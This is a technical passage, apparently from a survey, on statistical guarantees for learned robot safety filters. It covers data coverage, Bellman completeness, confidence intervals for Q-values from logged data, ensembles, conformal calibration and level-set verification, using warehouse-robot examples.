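To bound the error for one pair (s,a), engineers must apply the identity with that pair as the starting point. The data must then cover everything the policy does from the first step on. That step has weight 1−γ in the visit distribution, so the density ratio is at least (1−γ)/p_D(s,a). If γ = 0.99 and the pair makes up a millionth of the data, C is at least 10,000. If positions and speeds are continuous, every exact pair has probability zero under the data distribution, so the ratio is infinite. A uniform bound for a real robot therefore depends on an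 assumption about how Q varies between neighbouring states.

Jiang and Xie make the same distinction for policy evaluation. Coverage of the average features guarantees only that the overall value is accurate. For Q̂ to be accurate as a function over a set of starting state-action pairs, the data must cover the pairs that the policy goes on to visit from them, in the stronger, squared sense.

### What the function class has to contain

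So far we have assumed that the residual on the data is small. Whether training can make it small depends on the class F of functions it chooses from, such as those a given neural network can represent.

Realizability means that F contains the true Q. With sufficient data, this condition is enough in ordinary prediction problems but not in reinforcement learning. Jiang and Xie cite a 1996 result by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy that repeated fitting can diverge even with infinite data, exact optimisation and a one-parameter class that contains the true Q.

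An example with two positions shows how the mismatch can enlarge the error. The robot moves from the first position to the second and stays there. Nothing ever goes wrong, so the true Q is zero in both. Let Q̂ be w in the first position and 2w in the second. The class is realizable because w = 0 gives the true Q. Each round of training fits a new w to the discounted estimate at the next position, which is 2γw from either position. If the data contain both positions equally often, the best fit is 1.2γw. With γ = 0.99, w grows by 18.8% per round. An initial error of −0.01 becomes about −9.8 after 40 rounds, and a filter using this Q̂ would allow everything.

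The mismatch is the cause. A robot that starts in the first position makes 1% of its discounted visits there and 99% to the second. If the data had these proportions, each round would multiply w by 0.9925, and the error would slowly shrink toward zero.

Bellman completeness rules out this failure for any mix of data. It requires that the Bellman update of every function in F is also in F. The example violates this because the update produces the value 2γw in both positions, but every function in the class has a second value double its first. Each fit can therefore only approximate the update, and the next round starts from that approximation. Jiang and Xie point out that a richer class does not necessarily fix the problem. Adding functions helps with realizability, but the updates of the new functions must also be in the class, so a larger class can violate completeness more than a smaller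 one. *When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning? (2022)* describes completeness as very hard to meet and unlikely to hold in practice.

Completeness also solves a problem with measuring the residual. The residual contains an average over possible next states, but each record has only one. For the blind corner at full speed, Q is 0.059, but the target from a single record is either 1 (a collision) or 0.02 (the later risk), so the mean squared difference is about 0.037 even though the residual is zero. A residual of 0.001 would add only a millionth to this. Engineers can't ignore the noise as a constant, because it depends on the candidate function. A candidate with flatter values at the next states has less noise and can look better even when it is wrong.

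With a simulator, one could draw two independent next states from the same state and action and multiply the two differences, which cancels the noise on average. Logged data do not allow this, but one can instead fit a second function to the same targets and subtract its remaining error as an estimate of the noise. This works if the second function can represent the updated candidate, which completeness guarantees.

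For a single fixed policy, a moderate C, realizability and completeness are together sufficient for the error bound above, but other conditions can also give guarantees. *Bellman Residual Orthogonalization* gives them under a much weaker form of realizability, which only requires the class to contain a function with the correct overall value and a residual that averages to zero under certain chosen weightings. As the speed example shows, a correct overall value is of little use to a filter.

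### When the conditions fail

If an action never appears in the data and nothing else is known about it, no method can reliably estimate its risk. For example, two warehouses might differ only in the risk of taking a blind corner at full speed, which is 0.01 in one and 0.9 in the other. If no operator ever tried it, both warehouses produce the same logs. Any method then gives the same estimate for both, which must be badly wrong for at least one of them.

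Learning can fail even with good coverage. Foster and colleagues showed that realizability and coverage do not suffice for efficient learning, even if the data cover every policy and the class contains the Q-function of every policy. This had been an open question, according to *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues, 2024). Learning is "efficient" here if the amount of data it needs does not grow with the number of states or exponentially with the length of the task.

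*On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) collects the results on finding a near-optimal policy. Q\* is the Q-function of the best possible policy.

| The class contains | The data cover | Complete? | Enough for efficient learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q of every policy | every policy | not required | no |
| Q* | every possible next state (push-forward coverage) | not required | yes |
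| Q* | every policy | yes | yes |
| Q of every policy | one good policy | yes | yes |
| Q*, in a linear class | the best policy | yes | yes |
| Q*, in a general class | the best policy | yes | no |

Push-forward coverage is the strictest of these data conditions. It limits how much more likely a next state can be after any single action than it is in the data. Golowich and Moitra proved the linear case, and Liu, Snyder and Wei added the result in the last row.

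### A small confidence set that does not settle the decision

Liu, Snyder and Wei's new result is surprising because the learner can estimate Q* well and still be unable to choose. Under realizability, partial coverage and completeness, the learner can build a small confidence set that contains Q* with high probability, and every function in the set has a small average residual along the best policy's path.

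Their counterexample needs only four candidate functions. It can be described as a warehouse problem, with rewards instead of costs. The robot first picks one of two corridors. The first gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, and the second gives the same reward with probability 1/2 + Δ, where Δ is tiny. The first corridor leads to dock A and the second to dock B, each through one of a huge number of intermediate positions. At either dock, the robot chooses among three manoeuvres, x, y and z. Manoeuvre z gives a reward of 1 at dock B and 0 at dock A. One of x and y gives a reward of −2 at both docks, while the other gives 1 at dock A and 0 at dock B. Of these manoeuvres, the data contain only z.

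The best policy takes the better corridor, arrives at dock B and does z, for an expected total of 3/2 + Δ. The data cover this policy well, with C = 2. The learner does not know which corridor is better or which of x and y is harmful. Each unknown has two possibilities, so there are four possible functions, and all four give the same value for the best policy.

Taking the wrong corridor loses the learner 1 + Δ, whereas the loss under Q* is only Δ. Q* includes a reward of 1 that is available at dock A, but collecting it requires knowing whether x or y is harmful, and neither appears in any record. The learner's best choice at dock A is therefore z, which has a reward of 0. A learner who has to guess the corridor loses a little over 1/2 on average.

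The learner can find the right corridor from the data in only two ways. It can compare the rewards, which takes on the order of 1/Δ² samples. Or, because each record covers a single step, it can look for an intermediate position that appears in both a first-step record and a second-step record. As in the birthday problem, the number of samples this takes is about the square root of the number of positions. The number of positions can be arbitrarily large and Δ arbitrarily small, so no fixed amount of data is enough. Whole runs would reveal the corridors in this simple version, but Liu, Snyder and Wei have a longer version in which even whole runs are not enough unless their number grows exponentially with the length of the task.

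There is no contradiction, because the confidence set is small in the sense that its functions agree or nearly agree along the best policy's path. Off that path, their values for the same manoeuvre differ by as much as 3. Q* also assumes that the robot will act optimally later, which a robot that has to learn from these data can't do.

Liu, Snyder and Wei accordingly split the loss into an estimation error and a "decision complexity", which measures how much a careful choice can still lose when any function in the set could be the true one. In another of their examples, one candidate function assigns action x a value of 1 and y a value of 0, a second reverses these values, and both assign z a value of 0.99. The decision is easy despite the complete uncertainty about x and y, because choosing z loses only 0.01 whichever candidate is correct. They prove that the decision complexity is also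 controlled when the best action is better than the rest by a clear margin, or when the objective includes a suitable penalty for departing from a reference policy. They do not prove that their measure is the best possible, and they concede that the recommended choice is difficult to compute exactly.

The counterexample does not apply if Q describes one fixed policy, such as braking to a stop after the proposed action, because the learner does not have to discover the best continuation. The result is more relevant to the safety margin value, which assumes the best possible steering and so can correctly indicate that a safe way out exists even when the data do not determine which manoeuvre it is.

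### What the engineers can measure

The engineers know the discount factor and the size of the function class. They can compute Σ_D directly from the logs, see which actions are missing, and estimate how often states and actions occur, although this estimate gets harder as the number of sensors grows.

They cannot generally compute C. It depends on how often the new policy visits each state-action pair, which depends on how the warehouse responds to the policy. Jiang and Xie call the coefficient generally inaccessible for this reason. Running the new policy would provide the missing visits, but the threshold is supposed to make that step safe. A simulator can provide them only if it resembles the real warehouse. Liu, Swaminathan and colleagues set C = U/b, which replaces the unknown ratio with one based on an assumed limit U on how often any policy can visit any one pair.

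Realizability and completeness are also assumptions, and a low training error confirms neither. The training error combines the mean squared residual with noise, and the two can't be separated without completeness or several next states sampled from the same state and action.

A weighted average of the residual is easier to estimate than a weighted average of its square. The engineers can fix any weighting in advance, multiply each record's one-step difference by its weight, and take the mean. The noise cancels as the number of records grows. If the weights equaled the density ratio p_π/p_D, this mean divided by 1−γ would estimate the average error in Q̂ itself, without assuming completeness, and some confidence intervals build on this. The density ratio is unknown, so the engineers have to assume that it lies in some class of candidate weightings.

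## How is a confidence interval for a Q-value computed from logged data?

A confidence interval for a Q-value is easiest to compute when the engineers can repeatedly test one fixed policy from one state and action, chosen in advance. They can then compute it by counting collisions, without a density ratio or a function class. Logged data make the calculation harder because they contain single steps instead of repeated trials, and because the actions came from another policy.

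### Independent test runs

Suppose the robot takes the blind corner at moderate speed 1,000 times, finishes each delivery under the same policy, and collides 10 times. The estimate is Q̂ = 0.01. For the average of n independent results that all lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives the one-sided confidence radius

ε = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

At δ = 0.05 this radius is about 0.039, so the upper limit on Q is 0.049. The exact binomial limit is the collision probability at which ten or fewer collisions in 1,000 runs would happen 5% of the time. It is about 0.017, which makes the radius 0.007.

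Hoeffding's radius is more than five times as large because it has to hold for any results between 0 and 1, including coin tosses, which have the largest possible variance. The average of 1,000 coin tosses has a standard deviation of 0.016, while the average of 1,000 runs with a collision probability of 0.017 has a standard deviation of 0.004. This explains a factor of about 3.9. The remaining factor of 1.4 comes from Hoeffding's formula bounding the tail of the distribution instead of calculating it. With a limit of d = 0.05, the engineers could accept at most 11 collisions using Hoeffding's bound and about 38 using the binomial calculation. Reducing Hoeffding's radius to 0.007 would take about 31,000 runs.

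The binomial calculation works only for yes-or-no outcomes. If the outcome is an amount of damage, the engineers can use an empirical Bernstein inequality, which replaces the worst-case variance with the observed one. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) uses such an inequality to decide when a new policy is safe to deploy. For the ten collisions, the inequality gives a radius of about 0.017, between the other two radii.

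People often use a normal approximation because, according to *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015), strict intervals are usually too pessimistic. Here the approximation gives an upper limit of 0.015, slightly below the exact one. It is much less accurate when collisions are rarer. If the true risk is 0.001, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 runs contain no collision, in which case the observed variance and the upper limit are both zero. The limit is therefore below the true risk at least 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. The exact limit after 1,000 runs without a collision is 0.003.

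### Visit counts and the Bellman update

Logs rarely contain many complete runs from the same state and action, but they can contain many single steps. Suppose the warehouse is simple enough for a table of states, and let N(s,a) be the number of records of the pair (s,a). Each record gives a one-step target for the failure probability: 1 if the robot collided, and otherwise the Q-value at the next state. If that value were known, the average target would be within

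b(s,a) = √(ln(1/δ)/(2N(s,a)))

of the true Q on the dangerous side, with probability at least 1 − δ. With 1,000 records, b is 0.039, and with 10 records it is 0.39. (For a bound on all pairs at once, δ must be smaller for each pair, which enlarges every radius.) The logs can come from any policy, since the target uses the action that π would pick in the next state, whatever the operator did there.

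The Q-value at the next state is of course not known. Pessimistic Q-learning gets around this by adding the radius in every update:

U(s,a) = (average target, with U as the value of the next state) + b(s,a).

We can show that U is an upper limit on Q by working backwards from the end of the delivery, where both are zero. At each earlier step, suppose the targets were computed with the true Q. The true Q is unknown, but it is a fixed function, so Hoeffding's inequality applies, and the average of these targets plus b(s,a) is at least Q(s,a). If U is at least Q at every next state, the targets computed with U are at least as high, so U(s,a) is also at least Q(s,a). Repeating this argument gives U ≥ Q at every step. When Q predicts reward, the same method subtracts b to get a lower limit.

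The total radius ε, the gap between U and the ordinary estimate, follows a Bellman equation of its own:

ε(s,a) = b(s,a) + γ × (average of ε(s′,a′) over the recorded next states).

For example, suppose the logs contain 1,000 records of the corner. Half of them lead to a main aisle with 100,000 records and half to a side aisle with 10, and the delivery ends after the next step. With γ = 1, the total radius at the corner is 0.039 + 0.5 × 0.004 + 0.5 × 0.39, or about 0.23. Counting only the visits to the corner would give a radius of 0.039.

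The disadvantage is that the radii add up across steps. If each of 400 steps has 1,000 records, the bound on the total radius is about 15, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. A thousand complete test runs give a radius of 0.039 for the whole delivery.

### Linear features

With continuous speeds and positions, most pairs have a count of zero, so the radius has to come from similar pairs. If Q is linear in a list of features φ(s,a), the standard radius is the elliptical norm

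b(s,a) = β √(φ(s,a)ᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ(s,a)),

where Λ is the sum of φφᵀ over all records, usually with a small multiple of the identity matrix added so that it has an inverse. The factor β depends on the noise, the number of features and δ. If every pair has its own feature, the square root is 1/√N(s,a), so the visit count is a special case.

For a straight-line function of speed fitted to 1,000 records, half at 0.5 m/s and half at 1 m/s, the expression under the root is 1/500 at 1 m/s, 1/100 at 1.5 m/s and about 1/12 at 3 m/s. The logs therefore give the same precision at those speeds as 500, 100 and about 12 direct records. The radius grows away from the data, as it should, but only at the rate a straight line implies, so it does not account for a sudden jump in risk at higher speeds.

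### Reweighting complete runs

Another approach is importance weighting, which weights each logged run by the probability that the new policy would take the same actions, divided by the probability that the old policy would. Yang and colleagues use it for the samples from their dual policy. The weighted average is unbiased if the old policy had some chance of taking every action the new one takes.

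The weighted estimate can have a high variance. Suppose a route has ten junctions where the operator turned left or right at random, and the new policy always turns left. On average, one run in 1,024 matches the new policy and gets a weight of 1,024, while the others get zero. Of 10,000 logged runs, only about ten match. If none of those ten ended in a collision, the exact 95% upper limit on the collision risk is still 0.26. Hoeffding's inequality gives a radius of 12.5 because the weighted results can be as large as 1,024.

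With twenty junctions, there is only a 1% chance that any of the 10,000 runs matches. If none does, the estimated cost is zero and the new policy looks perfectly safe. This is a particular danger with costs, because when rewards are positive, an estimate of zero makes the policy look worthless and nobody deploys it by mistake. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) concludes that importance sampling with guaranteed intervals needs too much data to give tight bounds in fields such as robotics, where data are scarce.

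Two common estimators reduce the variance. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of runs, which introduces some bias. A doubly robust estimator starts from the prediction of a learned Q̂ and uses the weights only to correct its one-step errors. If Q̂ is accurate, these errors are small, so multiplying them by large weights adds less variance.

### Resampling the data

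The bootstrap replaces the formula for the radius with a simulation. The engineers draw n runs at random with replacement from the n logged runs, compute the estimate from the resampled data, and repeat perhaps 2,000 times. The 95th percentile of the results is the upper limit. In bootstrapped fitted Q-evaluation, the engineers train a new Q-function for the policy in each repetition by repeated Bellman updates on the resampled data.

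*Safe Evaluation For Offline Learning* (Radi, Hanna and colleagues, 2022) tested bootstrapped limits on MountainCar, a simulated task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. In each of ten rounds, a partly trained agent that took random actions 30% of the time supplied 300 new runs. The study used twenty runs to train a new policy and the rest to compute a 95% lower limit on that policy's reward, to see whether it already beat the old policy. The limit computed with weighted importance sampling never showed the improvement. The limits computed with a learned model of the environment and with a doubly robust estimator both showed it, for one learning algorithm in the fourth round.

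Radi and colleagues call these limits approximate because their error rate may exceed δ, and use them because the guaranteed limits are too loose. This is a serious drawback for a safety Q-function. If the logs contain no collision, no resampled data set contains one either, so a bootstrap of the observed collision rate gives an upper limit of zero, as does the normal approximation. The bootstrap also measures only how much the estimate varies with the sample. If the function class cannot represent a narrow hazard, every repetition smooths over it in the same way, and the interval can be tight around the wrong value.

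### Searching over weights and Q-functions

To account for errors in the model as well, several methods use the weighted residuals introduced at the end of the previous section. Let J be the policy's expected cost from its starting state s₀. For any weighting τ(s,a) and any candidate function q, define

L(τ,q) = (average over the data of τ(s,a)[c + γq(s′,a′) − q(s,a)])/(1−γ) + q(s₀,a₀),

where π picks a′ and a₀. With unlimited data, the true Q has an average residual of zero at every pair, so L(τ,Q) = J whatever the weights are. Q is unknown, but if it belongs to a class of candidates, J is at most the largest L(τ,q) in that class. This holds for every τ, so the engineers can search for the weighting that makes this upper limit lowest. If τ happens to equal the density ratio, L(τ,q) = J for every candidate and the uncertainty about q disappears.

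In a simple example, each record contains a single decision about how fast to take a corner. The operator took it fast in 10% of the records, with a collision risk of 0.06, and slowly in the rest, with a risk of 0.01. The new policy always drives fast, so J = 0.06. With all weights equal to 1, L = 0.015 + 0.9 × (q(fast) − q(slow)). If the candidates allow any difference from 0 to 0.2, J lies between 0.015 and 0.195. If the weights are instead the density ratio, which is 10 for fast driving and 0 for slow driving, L is 0.06 for every candidate. But large weights also increase the noise. With 1,000 records, the standard error of L at the true Q is about 0.004 under equal weights and 0.024 under the density ratio.

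*Non-asymptotic Confidence Intervals of Off-policy Evaluation* (Feng, Tang and Zhang, 2021) uses a kernel, a measure of similarity between state-action pairs, to test whether a candidate Q-function's residuals are consistent with zero. Its intervals hold for finite samples, even if the records depend on one another and come from a mixture of unknown policies. *CoinDICE* (Dai, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) instead uses empirical likelihood, where the interval is the range of estimates produced by all reweightings of the records that stay close to equal weights.

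### Separating sampling error from mismatch

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distributional Shift-Aware Off-Policy Interval Estimation*, object that such methods account either for errors in the model or for sampling noise, but not for both. Their interval contains a separate term for each. Written for costs, the upper limit is

J ≤ max over q of L̂(τ,q) + σ,

where L̂ is L computed from the n records. The maximum covers the error from using weights other than the density ratio. The term σ covers the sampling noise. It has to hold for all weightings in the chosen class, since the engineers pick τ after seeing the data, but only at the true Q. A poor class of weights makes the interval wider without making it invalid.

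The interval requires the true Q to be among the candidate functions. If the class contains only approximations of Q, the limits can be off by an unobservable amount. The interval also requires that each next state depend only on the recorded state and action. This condition fails if, for example, the operator took the corner fast only when he heard no forklift, and the log doesn't include sound. The method doesn't require the records to be independent or the policies that produced them to be known.

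A richer class of weights contains a better approximation to the density ratio but usually needs a larger σ. Zhou and colleagues say they remove this trade-off by taking the weights from a class of smooth functions with a bounded kernel norm, so that σ no longer depends on how complex the class is. Part of the trade-off remains, however, because σ still grows with the largest weight the class allows. One of their formulas limits the norm to 1, so if the kernel is also at most 1, no weight can exceed 1. The density ratio averages 1 over the data, so it exceeds 1 somewhere whenever the two policies visit different places, and these weights cannot match it there. The engineers must either accept a wide interval or allow larger weights and more noise.

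A second, pessimistic version subtracts a penalty from the lower limit on the reward, for example one proportional to the average of ½(τ−1)². The penalty is zero if the new policy visits the same states and actions as the data, and it grows with the mismatch. For costs, one would add the penalty to the upper limit.

Zhou and colleagues tested both versions on CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, and on a small artificial system, with as few as 200 records. Their intervals were much narrower than those from importance sampling. Bootstrapped fitted Q-evaluation gave even narrower intervals, but it was strongly biased and missed the true value. In one CartPole example, their best interval was 7.14 wide. If the reward is the usual 1 per step and γ is 0.95 as in their other tests, the total discounted reward cannot exceed 20, so the interval covers about a third of the possible range. An interval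 like this can help choose between policies but is far too wide for a collision limit of 0.05.

Another test used the lower limits to rank three policies with nearly equal rewards by how far they departed from the data. The pessimistic version ranked them correctly in 92 of 100 trials in one environment and 95 of 100 in the other, compared with 71 and 78 for the neutral version and 37 and 38 for importance sampling. The pessimistic version's result is unsurprising because it explicitly penalizes departures from the data.

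They also applied the method to insulin records from six patients with diabetes, about 360 hourly steps each. Two trained policies ranked above the clinicians' own decisions, and a random policy ranked below them, based on the intervals. This ordering is plausible, but nobody ran the policies on the patients, so the intervals can't be checked against true values.

### From the policy's average to one state and action

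All these intervals are for J, the policy's average value over its starting states. A filter checks Q(s,a) for a single action, and the estimate of that value can have a large error even when the interval for J is correct.

In principle, replacing q(s₀,a₀) in L with q(s,a) gives an interval for Q at (s,a). But the density ratio must then describe where the robot goes from (s,a), so the engineers would have to repeat the search over weights for every pair, and each interval would have its own chance of missing the true value.

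A confidence set of Q-functions avoids the repeated chances of failure. The engineers keep every candidate whose weighted average residual is within the noise allowance σ for all weightings in the class. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true Q is among them. If so, the largest value among the remaining candidates at (s,a) is an upper bound on Q(s,a), for all pairs at once. This uniform bound can be very loose, because the remaining candidates may predict any risk from 0 to 1 at a pair unlike any in the data.

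### Disagreement within an ensemble

An alternative that needs less computation is to train several networks on the same task and use the range of their predictions as the interval. *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a proof for an interval of this kind. Its controller, tested on simulated insulin dosing and navigation, predicts the near-term risk of each action and rejects actions whose predicted risk is above a threshold. It also trains an ensemble of Q-functions for the reward, five by default. It relies mostly on the highest of their values for low-risk actions and on the lowest for high-risk actions.

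The proof bounds the probability that the true value lies outside the ensemble's range, which happens when all M networks are too low or all are too high. If each network is independently too low with probability p, this probability is pᴹ + (1−p)ᴹ. With five networks, it is 6% for p = 0.5 and 59% for p = 0.9. At p = 0.9, getting it below 5% takes 29 networks.

Besides bounded rewards and a particular form of the value function, the proof assumes that the networks' errors are independent draws from one distribution. It also assumes that, at every state and action, each network's estimate has at least a fixed chance of being too high and at least a fixed chance of being too low. This last assumption takes for granted most of what an engineer would want to find out, because it rules out the case where the data cause all the networks to err in the same direction.

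In practice, all the networks learn from the same logged data, so a gap in the logs can make them all underestimate a risk. Suppose their estimates share an error with a standard deviation of 0.02, and each network adds its own error with a standard deviation of 0.005. The highest of five estimates is then below the true risk about 39% of the time, compared with 3% if the errors were independent and symmetric. With a hundred networks, the figure would still be about 27%.

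Treating the data as fixed may justify the independence assumption, since only the networks' random starting weights then differ. The other assumption must then hold for this particular data set, meaning that some starting weights must lead to estimates that are too high and others to estimates that are too low. If the data contain no crashes at the corner, nearly all starting weights may lead to underestimates of the risk.

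Even if the assumptions hold, the theorem gives a range for a proxy, the solution of a Bellman equation that uses a short window of recent observations and the predicted risk instead of the true risk. This solution is a value for reward, with a penalty for predicted risk. The safety check compares a single risk prediction with the threshold and adds no radius.

For the risk prediction, Liu, Chen and colleagues assume a uniform error bound and suggest Hoeffding's inequality with n training labels as an example. With 10,000 labels, the two-sided version gives a radius of 0.014. But Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error of an average over all 10,000 labels. If only ten concern a large insulin dose at low blood sugar, the predicted risk for that dose could be off by much more. A uniform bound would have to account for the function class and how the labels are spread over situations.

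In simulation, the controller kept adult patients in the target glucose range 82% of the time, more than any other method tested, though their blood sugar was too low more often than with three of those methods. Changing the number of networks made little difference. These results measure the quality of control, not how often the ensemble's range contains the true value. Disagreement among the networks can still serve as a warning that a situation is unfamiliar, but an engineer has to calibrate it on separate data before using it as a radius.

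### Certificates for the probability of exceeding a budget

Sometimes the requirement concerns the total cost of a run. The robot may occasionally scrape shelves, but the discounted damage from a delivery must stay within a budget K in at least 95% of deliveries. A limit on expected damage does not express this requirement directly. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, compute an upper bound on the probability of exceeding the budget. Their method partly resembles pessimistic Q-learning, but its radii do not combine by simple addition.

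The probability of exceeding the budget depends on how much damage the robot has already done, so the method adds the remaining budget k and the time t to the state. It cuts off the run at a step H after which discounting makes all further damage negligible, and sets aside a small allowance for the rest. It also rounds the starting budget down and each cost up, so that a run that passes the rounded test also passes the real one. The probability of failure then obeys

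q(s,k,t) = Σ P(s′|s,a) q(s′, k − cost, t+1),

with the sum taken over next states s′, and q = 1 at the end if the budget is negative and 0 otherwise.

The transition probabilities P are unknown. For each state-action pair, the method draws n next states and forms the set of all distributions close enough to the observed frequencies. Lu and Yi measure closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, in the direction that allows a next state to have positive probability even if it never appeared in the sample. At each step of the recursion, the method uses the distribution in this set that gives the highest probability of failure. If all the sets contain the true distributions, the resulting table gives upper bounds on the true failure probability for all states, remaining budgets and times at once. The same sets work for every policy, including one that the engineers choose after looking at the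 data.

The gain in precision comes from summing the divergences of the steps before converting them to an error in probability. The divergence between the distributions of whole runs is at most this sum, and the error in a probability is at most the square root of half the sum. The bound therefore grows with √H instead of H. Suppose there are 10,000 state-action pairs with at most two possible next states each, a million samples per pair, and 400 steps. Adding the errors of the steps bounds the error in the failure probability by 1.44. Summing the divergences first bounds it by 0.07, although the certificate can exceed the true probability by up to twice that.

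Lu and Yi also prove a lower bound on the number of samples. In the worst case, any method that returns a safe and nearly optimal policy with probability at least 2/3 needs at least a constant times

|S||A| × [1/((1−γ)³g²) + 1/((1−γ)m²)]

samples, where |S||A| is the number of state-action pairs and g is the acceptable loss of reward. The margin m is the amount by which the policy used for comparison stays below the allowed failure probability. Their own method achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors. The second term is the price of certifying safety close to the limit: halving the margin quadruples it, and no cleverer algorithm can avoid this in general.

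The matching upper bound needs more than logged data. It assumes a simulator that can produce n next states for every state-action pair, a known limit on the number of possible next states, and a solver that can find a nearly optimal policy among the certified ones. Lu and Yi show that exact planning of this kind is NP-hard, so the solver may take impractically long on large problems. The lower bound also applies to logged data if the operator's choices don't reveal which actions are good, because a learner with a simulator could generate such logs itself.

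They tested the method on a simulated power grid with one battery, where the probability of too much overload had to stay below 0.15. With 1,500 samples per state-action pair, it returned a policy in 59 of 60 trials. With 5,000, it found the best deterministic policy in all 60. A comparison method used the same sets of distributions but limited the expected overload strictly enough to guarantee the same limit on the probability. It returned no policy at any tested sample size up to 10,000. With a million samples it returned one whose reward was only about 0.2% lower, so the certificate's main benefit in this test was needing far fewer samples.

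## Can tests on held-out runs set the threshold directly?

Confidence intervals from logged data depend on assumptions about the function class, the weights or the networks. Engineers can avoid these assumptions by keeping some runs out of training, measuring the prediction errors on them, and using the size of those errors to set the threshold. This technique, conformal calibration, works with any Q̂, even a badly trained one. But it needs runs of the policy that the robot will use, and its guarantee holds on average over situations, not for each state and action.

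### A threshold from ranked errors

Suppose a network predicts, before each delivery, the smallest clearance the robot will have along the way. This is a safety margin value, so higher is safer. The engineers record 99 deliveries not used in training and score each one as the predicted clearance minus the actual clearance, so a high score means the network overestimated the clearance. They then take the 95th smallest score. If it is 12 cm, the robot starts a delivery only if the predicted clearance is above 12 cm.

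In general, with n calibration runs and an allowed error rate α, the engineers take the k-th smallest score, where k is (n+1)(1−α) rounded up. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) sets out the proof for robots, which uses only the scores' ranks. A new delivery adds one score to the n old ones. If the n+1 scores are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n+1. Without ties, it is at most the k-th smallest old score exactly when its rank is at most k, which has probability k/(n+1), and this is at least 1−α. Ties can only raise this probability.

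The proof uses no property of the network or of the error distribution. A poor network has larger errors and so gets a larger offset. Since k can't exceed n, a 95% guarantee needs at least 19 runs.

The 95% is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. With 99 runs, about one set in twenty gives an offset that covers less than 91% of new deliveries. More runs reduce this variation.

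The guarantee means that at most 5% of all deliveries are both accepted by the filter and unsafe. An unsafe delivery has an actual clearance of zero or less, so the filter accepts it only if the prediction is more than 12 cm too high. But if the filter accepts only 10% of all deliveries, up to half of the accepted ones could be unsafe under this guarantee.

The method suits the safety margin value because, when chance plays no part, a single run is enough to measure it. A failure probability can't be measured from one run, so the chosen score bounds the outcome of the next run rather than Q. Suppose the true risk at the blind corner is 0.03 and Q̂ is also 0.03. The score, now the outcome minus the prediction, is 0.97 after a collision and −0.03 otherwise. With many runs and α = 0.05, the chosen score will almost always be −0.03, which would loosen the threshold. With α = 0.01, it will almost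 always be 0.97, which would rule out every action.

### Counting failures among accepted states

Level-set verification, a related method from reachability work, counts failures instead of ranking errors. Engineers sample N states at random from those the filter accepts, run the learned safety policy from each, and count the failures. If there are too many, they tighten the threshold and test again. They want to claim, with confidence 1−δ, that at most a fraction p of the accepted states is unsafe.

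If more than a fraction p were unsafe, N runs would all succeed with probability less than (1−p)ᴺ. The claim therefore holds after N runs without a failure if (1−p)ᴺ ≤ δ, which gives

N ≥ ln δ / ln(1−p).

For p = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, this is 6.908/0.01005 = 687.3, so the engineers need 688 runs. If one run fails, they need 920 in total. For any number of failures, they can use the same exact binomial limit as for repeated trials at a single corner, applied here to a random sample of states.

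The required number of runs grows much faster when we lower the allowed failure rate p than when we raise the confidence 1 − δ. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (Feng, Qiu and Bansal, 2025) uses p = 0.001 and δ = 10⁻¹⁶, which takes about 36,800 runs without a failure. The tenfold lower p multiplies the number of runs by ten, while the far smaller δ multiplies it by only 5.3. This many runs is practical in a simulator but rarely on a real robot.

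Verification cannot make up for a poor value function. In one of the paper's tests, a simulated drone moves up and down between a floor and a ceiling, and the truly safe states make up 26.2% of the state space. The paper's own training method produced a verified safe set covering 24.6% of the space. Two other methods produced none, although one of them had learned from about ten million samples. Tightening the threshold removes the states with the lowest predicted safety first, so it only helps if most of the unsafe states are ranked near the bottom.

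Testing many thresholds on the same runs also weakens the guarantee, because each one has a chance to pass by luck. If the engineers test 100 thresholds and keep the loosest one that passes, they can correct for this by dividing δ by 100, which raises the number of runs required from 688 to 1,146. They can avoid the correction by testing the strictest threshold first, loosening it in fixed steps, and stopping at the first one that fails. They would then accept a threshold that is too loose only if the first such threshold passed its test, which has a probability of at most δ.

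### Safe Flow Q-Learning

Tayal, Tayal and Prakash (2026), in *Safe Flow Q-Learning*, combine level-set verification with a policy that learns from fixed logs. Their danger signal ℓ(s) is positive in failure states and negative elsewhere, so higher means more danger and the basic threshold is zero. The safety Q-function learns from the target

max{ℓ(s), γV̂(s′)},

where V̂(s′) is the estimated danger of the next state. This "max-backup" is the recursion for the safety margin value with the sign reversed.

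To compute V̂, the algorithm fits a value close to the lowest danger among the recorded actions in each state. It never has to estimate the danger of an unrecorded action, so it avoids the extrapolation errors that Kumar and colleagues found. Tayal and colleagues call the result conservative, but favouring the lowest danger estimates biases it towards optimism. The method in their main text offsets this by training two safety critics and using the higher danger estimate. The appendix instead describes using the lower estimate, which would add to the optimism.

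In an endless task, the discount also keeps the exact solution from ever falling below zero, so no state would count as safe. For a robot that stays safe forever with ℓ = −1, the formula becomes V = max{−1, γV}, and for γ below 1 the only solution is V = 0. If runs end, safe states have negative values, but the discount shrinks them towards zero. The discounted form of Fisac and colleagues avoids this and gives −1 for the robot that stays safe forever.

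The policy is a network that outputs a single action, and training keeps it close to the logged behaviour. If the critic estimates the danger of that action at zero or above, training lowers the danger and ignores reward. Otherwise, training raises the reward. In the boat task below, the policy took 0.14 seconds of computing per episode, compared with about 0.35 seconds for two earlier methods that generate 16 candidate actions and choose among them.

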